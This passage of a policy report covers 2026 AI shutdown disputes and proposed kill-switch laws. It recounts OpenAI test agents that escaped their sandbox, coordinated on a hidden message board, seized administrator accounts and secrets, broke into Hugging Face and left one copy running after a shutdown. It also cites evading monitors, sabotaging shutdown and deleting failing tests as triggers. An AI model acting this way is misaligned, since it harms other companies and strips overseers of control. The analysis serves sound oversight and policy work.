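The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic says several less capable models could also find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security expert with whom Anthropic shared the report, thought the government's response was out of proportion. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by taking the finding seriously.

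Outsiders could not judge this dispute on the evening of the withdrawal, because neither the order nor the evidence for it was public. The FAA's order grounding the 737 MAX, by contrast, set out its reasons and how to challenge it. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models but objected to the lack of a transparent process.

#### A staged return

On 26 June, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored that model worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also confirmed the change (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

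Anthropic says the filter it trained before the product returned blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding than the old safeguards did.

The withdrawal lasted 19 days. Anthropic's other models remained available throughout, so a shop could have kept its refund agent running if the agent program could switch models and staff had tested it with the replacement. Anthropic did not say in either announcement what happened to work that agents had left unfinished on the Friday evening, which would have been the most urgent question about a refund agent.

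### The intrusion at Hugging Face

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face could see the attack but not its source, and OpenAI didn't know that its agents had attacked another company.

The agents were taking a test of their ability to find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between Saturday 11 July and Monday 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". Its monitoring system uses a language model to pick out important signals from the daily noise.

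Staff removed the intruder's access, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. They could do this without knowing whose agents these were and without the model's cooperation. But they could protect only their own systems, and the agents were still running at OpenAI.

To find out what had happened, Hugging Face used other AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. Safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to an open-weight model on its own computers. It advises other companies to have such a model ready, which seems sensible for any firm that may have to investigate an agent quickly.

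#### Warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had several opportunities to stop its agents earlier:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, as well as agents accessing the internet when they should not have.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to agents in a security test and learned of the message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test.
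- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had made an internal service unavailable, staff found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline and restricted how agents could use it.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed the security tests. Agents reached the public internet the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) calls these missed warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response. The June decision belongs with the 340 cases in which Perez found that someone could have stopped a system but did not. OpenAI had a working monitoring tool, staff on call and full control of the test, so a better stop button would have made no difference.

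The restart on 7 July was arguably the worse mistake. The staff who investigated in June knew about the message board, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand its significance when they dealt with the outage. They repaired the faults they knew about and restarted the tests without establishing what the agents had been doing, which an aviation regulator would have wanted to know before letting an aircraft fly again.

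Most of the evidence about these decisions comes from OpenAI. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated. However, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore did not cover the June decision to let the test continue.

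#### Finding every copy

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert about the company's own systems. By then, OpenAI's agents had gained administrator control of part of its cloud infrastructure. They could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios.

The connection became clear on 20 July. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had left on another company's service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. A shared identifier for the agents, like the one that lets an exchange trace an order to an algorithm, might have led Hugging Face to OpenAI a week earlier, but only if the agents could not remove it.

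OpenAI stopped the active tests that day, disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. It then had to find everything else that ran on the same family of models. OpenAI reported that it had shut all of this down by 23 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model involved. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more version that was still running.

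A stop order can therefore look complete when it isn't. OpenAI owned the computers and the models and treated the matter as an emergency, but still missed a copy for six days. A company whose agents run on several outside services would need an up-to-date list of everywhere they run before it could credibly claim to have stopped them all.

#### What could not be restored

Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets, and it verified that its published software was clean. It regained control of its systems by rebuilding servers and replacing credentials. But the agents had downloaded four private code repositories and accessed some internal data, and nobody could make that material secret again.

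OpenAI says the test ran without the safeguards it uses in its products. When it ran a similar test with ChatGPT's agent program and standing instructions, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. An automatic reviewer would also have flagged many of the dangerous actions. These are OpenAI's own measurements, but it is reasonable to expect fewer such attacks from agents in ordinary use. The intrusion is stronger evidence about the people and procedures around the agents than about agents in ordinary use. Those people and procedures failed even though OpenAI was testing for this ability.

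## Proposed kill-switch laws and the arguments over them

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July 2026. Two days later, two members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill that would let the federal government order companies to shut down dangerous AI systems. In November, California's government published a plan for a similar state power. Neither proposal had become law by the end of the month. Both target the largest model developers, so they would affect the shop mainly by shutting down the model its refund agent runs on.

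### The bill California's governor vetoed

California's legislature passed an earlier kill-switch bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required the largest AI developers to undergo outside safety audits and build a kill switch, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Perez notes that the bill described the kill switch as the capability to enact a "full shutdown". The bill would also have made companies liable for harm, but only for mass casualties or damage above $500 million (Mehta Stein and Harris, *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, 2025).

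Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He called it "well-intentioned" but not the best way to protect the public, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*, writes that Newsom mainly objected to the bill covering all large models regardless of risk, instead of risky models of every size.

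That objection has some merit for agents, because a small model with access to a bank's payments could do more damage than a large one that only answers questions. But regulators can measure a model's size before anyone knows how customers will use it, and later proposals also rely on size. In 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks but does not require them to build a kill switch.

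### The AI Kill Switch Act

Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran sponsor the federal bill, H.R. 9917. Lieu argues that AI companies have no legal duty to keep a way to shut down their systems, even as those systems start to make financial transactions and control transport, according to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026). Several AI safety groups support the bill, including ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*.

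Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* sets out how the bill would work. A covered company would have to be able to do each of the following:

- refuse new requests to a model
- restrict users or block suspicious accounts
- reduce the model's computing power
- disable a single capability
- shut the model down completely

It might also have to move services that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version.

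The Homeland Security secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. An incident would qualify if an AI system's unintended behaviour killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in economic damage. Some signs of lost control would also qualify, even without any damage, including sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding actions from monitoring systems and gaining unauthorised access to the model's own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

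The company would carry out the order itself and confirm that it had done so. Officials would have no switch of their own, but they could check compliance through audits and inspections. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

On 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. If Congress doesn't, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it, though by then Lieu will be in the House leadership.

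### California's plan

Newsom returned to the idea after the summer's incidents. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on 18 September, did not create a kill switch. It told a state agency to recommend changes to the law by 16 November, and to consider at least four:

- placing independent evaluators inside AI companies
- having them verify the companies' safety documents
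- requiring a kill switch for frontier models (the most capable ones), with regular checks that it works
- making companies report more kinds of loss of control

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, goes further than the kill switch in Newsom's order and proposes that the state also be able to order a shutdown itself. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) adds that the state could limit the use of AI to develop more powerful AI.

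The company would be responsible for containing a dangerous model, and the state would step in only if the company failed or refused to act.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies whose system took over $100 million of computing to develop and earns at least $500 million a year from outside users | Large developers of frontier models |
| What they need | The ability to restrict, slow or shut down the model | A shutdown plan that an independent evaluator has checked |
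| Who can order a stop | The Homeland Security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | State officials |
| Trigger | A covered incident | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control |
| When the company must obey | As soon as practicable | Immediately, even if it challenges the order in court |
| Time limit for reporting incidents | 15 days | 48 hours for critical incidents, or 24 if a catastrophe is imminent |

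The plan needs legislation, and California's legislature returns on 7 December. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, promising to put "real shutdown authority into law". Rob Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* explains that a law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. An urgency law could take effect the day the governor signs it, but would need a two-thirds vote in both houses. Wiblin, who supports the plan, expects companies to challenge such a law on grounds of free speech, due process and California's reach beyond its borders.

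### Rival bills in Congress

Feldgoise and colleagues also cite a Senate bill, S. 5417, and a House bill from Representative Kean as recent proposals to require AI kill switches. They note that only some of the proposals let officials order a stop. Without such an order, a company with a well-tested switch may still decide not to use it.

Another House bill could weaken California's plan, though it doesn't mention shutdown. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would bar states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. California might keep its power to order a stop but lose the reports and audits it would use to decide when to do so. One of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed on 19 November letting states keep stricter rules, but Broadband Breakfast had seen no new bill text a week later.

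### The case for each approach

The best argument for a statutory emergency power is that the US government already stops AI models, but without clear rules. In June, it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Perez observes that the government has not stated the order's legal basis. OpenAI then delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request under voluntary agreements, though it protested. With a statute, companies could at least know in advance who can order a stop and on what grounds.

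Opponents can reply that existing law and the companies' own controls are enough. A company knows its systems better than any official and can act sooner. If its agents cause harm, the courts can hold it responsible, and California's attorney general is already suing OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, quoted in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), accepts that companies sometimes need to shut systems down, but he doesn't accept that one breach justifies a government mandate. This approach costs the least, but a lawsuit comes after the damage, and OpenAI's staff let the test continue despite an alert.

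A third view is that governments should develop standards and outside checks before taking stronger powers. Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which premature rules may entrench bad policy, while waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 addresses this by letting companies design their own safety practices and giving the state ways to verify their claims. This is a sensible way to learn which shutdown methods work, but it is slow. Newsom's order gives the state until May 2027 just to publish the application rules for independent evaluators. Tino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, is also Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, so its argument for trusting companies is not wholly independent.

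Perez proposes a wider reform because control of an agent is divided among several companies. Whoever controls a point where an agent can be halted would have a duty to preserve that ability. Officials could issue emergency orders for infrastructure such as servers and networks. Regulators and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence needed to justify a stop. Perez assumes that some stops will fail, so he also wants backup measures, including fallbacks that do not rely on AI.

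For the refund agent, the payment service would have to be able to block the agent without the model provider's help. The shop might keep a way to pay urgent refunds by hand. Dividing the duties this way suits agents much better than placing them on the model company alone. It would also bind many firms that have never built an AI model, so lawmakers would need to scale the duties to the firm's size and the risk. A small shop could reasonably be required to keep a separate payment key for its agent, but not to run annual shutdown drills.

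### Whether government could act in time

Thierer thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use the federal bill quickly enough to deal with a cyber intrusion. He is surely right about the fastest incidents. The shop's refund agent did its damage in twenty minutes, long before an official could have consulted two other departments.

In the June withdrawal, users lost access the day after Amazon's warning, which shows that officials can act faster than critics might expect. But Anthropic complied, everyone knew which models to withdraw, and no agent was operating outside human control.

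The July intrusion is a harder test of the reporting deadlines. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. If the company had treated the alert as a reportable loss of control, California's 48-hour limit would have required it to report to officials by 29 June, 12 days before the attack. The federal bill's 15-day limit would have expired on 12 July, a day after the attack began.

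The federal bill might not have applied to the attack, which began in a security test and involved an unreleased model. The bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems that companies offer to others. A lawyer could argue that agents breaking into another company are no longer taking part in a structured test, but the sponsors should not rely on that argument to cover their main example. They could keep the exclusion for harmless tests and remove it once an agent reaches an outside system.

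Even a prompt report would have helped only if officials had understood it better than OpenAI did. Officials with only the staff's summary would probably have agreed that the test could continue. Outside evaluators with access to the agents' messages might have reached a different conclusion, so the right to evidence in Perez's reform may matter more than a faster order.

A government power is therefore better suited to a danger that lasts for days, or to a company that refuses to act. It cannot replace automatic limits or an employee with authority to stop the agent. A duty to build and test the switch could still help in a fast incident, because the company could use it without waiting for an order.

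### Whether a shutdown could do more harm than the incident

Both proposals try to limit the side effects of a shutdown. The federal bill requires orders to match the severity and urgency of the incident. California's plan calls for the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

Past damage is a poor guide to whether a shutdown is proportionate. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year from one model. A 19-day shutdown, as long as the Fable 5 withdrawal, would cost it about $520 million in revenue, before counting its customers' losses. That is five times the $100 million in damage that would count as a covered incident under the federal bill. The shutdown could still be right if a far worse attack might come within the next week, but it would be hard to defend if the damage had ended and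 blocking one account would prevent a repeat.

Narrow measures can disrupt agents too. Blocking new requests to a model lets it finish the answers it has already started. But an agent needs a new answer after every tool call, so this would leave the refund agent's work half done, just as a full shutdown would.

A backup model may behave differently, so switching to one automatically could introduce new errors during an emergency. The duties that Anadolu Agency lists would require the model company to notify affected users where possible, but not to bring their unfinished work to a safe state. Except in the most urgent cases, a better shutdown order would first block new tasks and give existing ones a few minutes to finish or cancel cleanly.

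### Who answers for a wrongful stop

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. H.R. 9917 gives more detail on all three than this criticism suggests, but some of its triggers can be interpreted broadly. One trigger, as Anadolu Agency paraphrases it, is an AI system pursuing "a goal its developer never intended", which could describe a model planning a cyberattack or a coding agent that deletes a failing test to make a program appear to work.

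Thierer fears that officials would use the power "in the wrong ways". A government might, for instance, exaggerate a security risk to punish a company it dislikes. The Fable 5 dispute does not show that this happened, but the secrecy around the order meant outsiders could not rule it out. A narrow legal test would offer little protection if officials could keep secret the facts they claimed met it.

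California's plan would let a developer challenge an order and ask a court to suspend it, but the order would stay in force unless the court agreed. This is a reasonable compromise, because an emergency power would be useless if developers could delay every order. Lifting a wrongful order, however, does not compensate the developer, or a hospital whose scheduling agent stopped working. Perez argues that the law has to settle who is responsible when a stop fails, comes too late or turns out to be wrongful. Lawmakers could set up a limited compensation fund, or at least require officials to publish their reasons within a few days, with secret details removed.

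A company might also ignore a justified order. The federal bill's maximum fine is $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year, so a company whose model earned more than that could keep running it and take in more than it paid in fines. Running costs, customers and the threat of further court action would give the company other reasons to obey. Still, a fine based on revenue would deter the largest companies more and be fairer to those that barely meet the bill's threshold.

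### Models that anyone can download

None of these orders would work well on an open-weight model, because the developer can stop distributing it but cannot switch off copies that others have downloaded. California's report concedes that models already running on independent servers are difficult to disable, according to the Emirati newspaper article *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* in Al Bayan. The plan would have companies prepare shutdown procedures with cloud providers, but that cannot help with a copy on someone's own computer.

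The federal bill covers companies that run a system and sell access to it. A company that only published a model's weights would probably fall outside it. One that also sold access might have to shut down its own service, but anyone who had downloaded the weights could keep running the model.

Emergency powers over infrastructure would reach further. A cloud provider could shut down the servers running a dangerous agent without knowing who trained its model, and a network operator could block its traffic. Either would first have to find the agent and distinguish it from legitimate customers using the same model. Ordering every cloud provider to remove that model would be much broader, and could hinder the people responding to the incident. Hugging Face itself used an open-weight model to investigate the July attack.

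Governments would still be unable to shut down open-weight models running on servers abroad or on private servers that nobody has identified. For these models, they have to rely more on checks before release, security at the systems agents might target, and limits on what an agent's credentials allow. This is a strong objection to presenting a kill switch as a complete solution, but it does little to weaken the case for requiring one for the closed models that many businesses use.

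### Whether a minimum becomes the target

Thierer also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's requirements and then stop competing to do better. The risk is greatest if the law is a checklist. For example, a developer could show an inspector that it can disable a user's account, even though an agent with a stolen password could switch to another account.

Kill-switch laws should require tests of whether a shutdown works, rather than only checking that a button exists. California's plan moves in this direction. According to Wiblin, companies would have to look for ways a shutdown might fail, such as the model resisting, its weights being copied elsewhere or outsiders gaining access to the controls. Independent evaluators would check the plan and could make the tests harder as models improved.

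Those evaluators may become too lenient. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. California's report suggests that the state could assign evaluators and revoke the licences of those that lack independence. This would reduce the commercial pressure, but the state would need enough qualified people to choose from, and Wiblin thinks there are too few now.

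Thierer's warning also assumes that companies would otherwise compete on safety. Some do, but customers can seldom tell whether one provider's emergency shutdown works better than another's. Publishing the results of standard tests would give companies a reason to exceed the minimum. Without a minimum, a company could save money by skipping the tests, and its customers would not know.

### Restart, records and repair

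The federal bill is strongest on records. After an emergency order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and its operational records, so investigators could rerun the model after the company stopped selling it. But to trace a harmful action from the model to the person it affected, they would also need records from the shop and the payment service, which the bill does not cover.

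California's plan would require the state's emergency office to investigate after every shutdown order and update its safety guidance. Officials would also have to lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The danger from a faulty model may pass as soon as someone turns it off, so officials should have to decide whether it would return if the model were restarted. They could allow a limited restart after an independent evaluator had reproduced the fault and tested the repair, as the FAA did with the Boeing 737 MAX.

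The proposals offer much less to people an agent has already harmed. SB 1047 would have helped some victims sue, but only after a disaster. Neither the federal bill nor California's recommendations, as described by Anadolu Agency and CalMatters, include a duty to reverse what an agent did.

That omission is defensible in a law about emergencies, since the Homeland Security secretary is in a poor position to reclaim £60 from each of 200 customers. But an order could require the model company to tell its business customers which requests the fault may have affected and when. The shop could then start checking its payments the same day instead of waiting for customers to complain.
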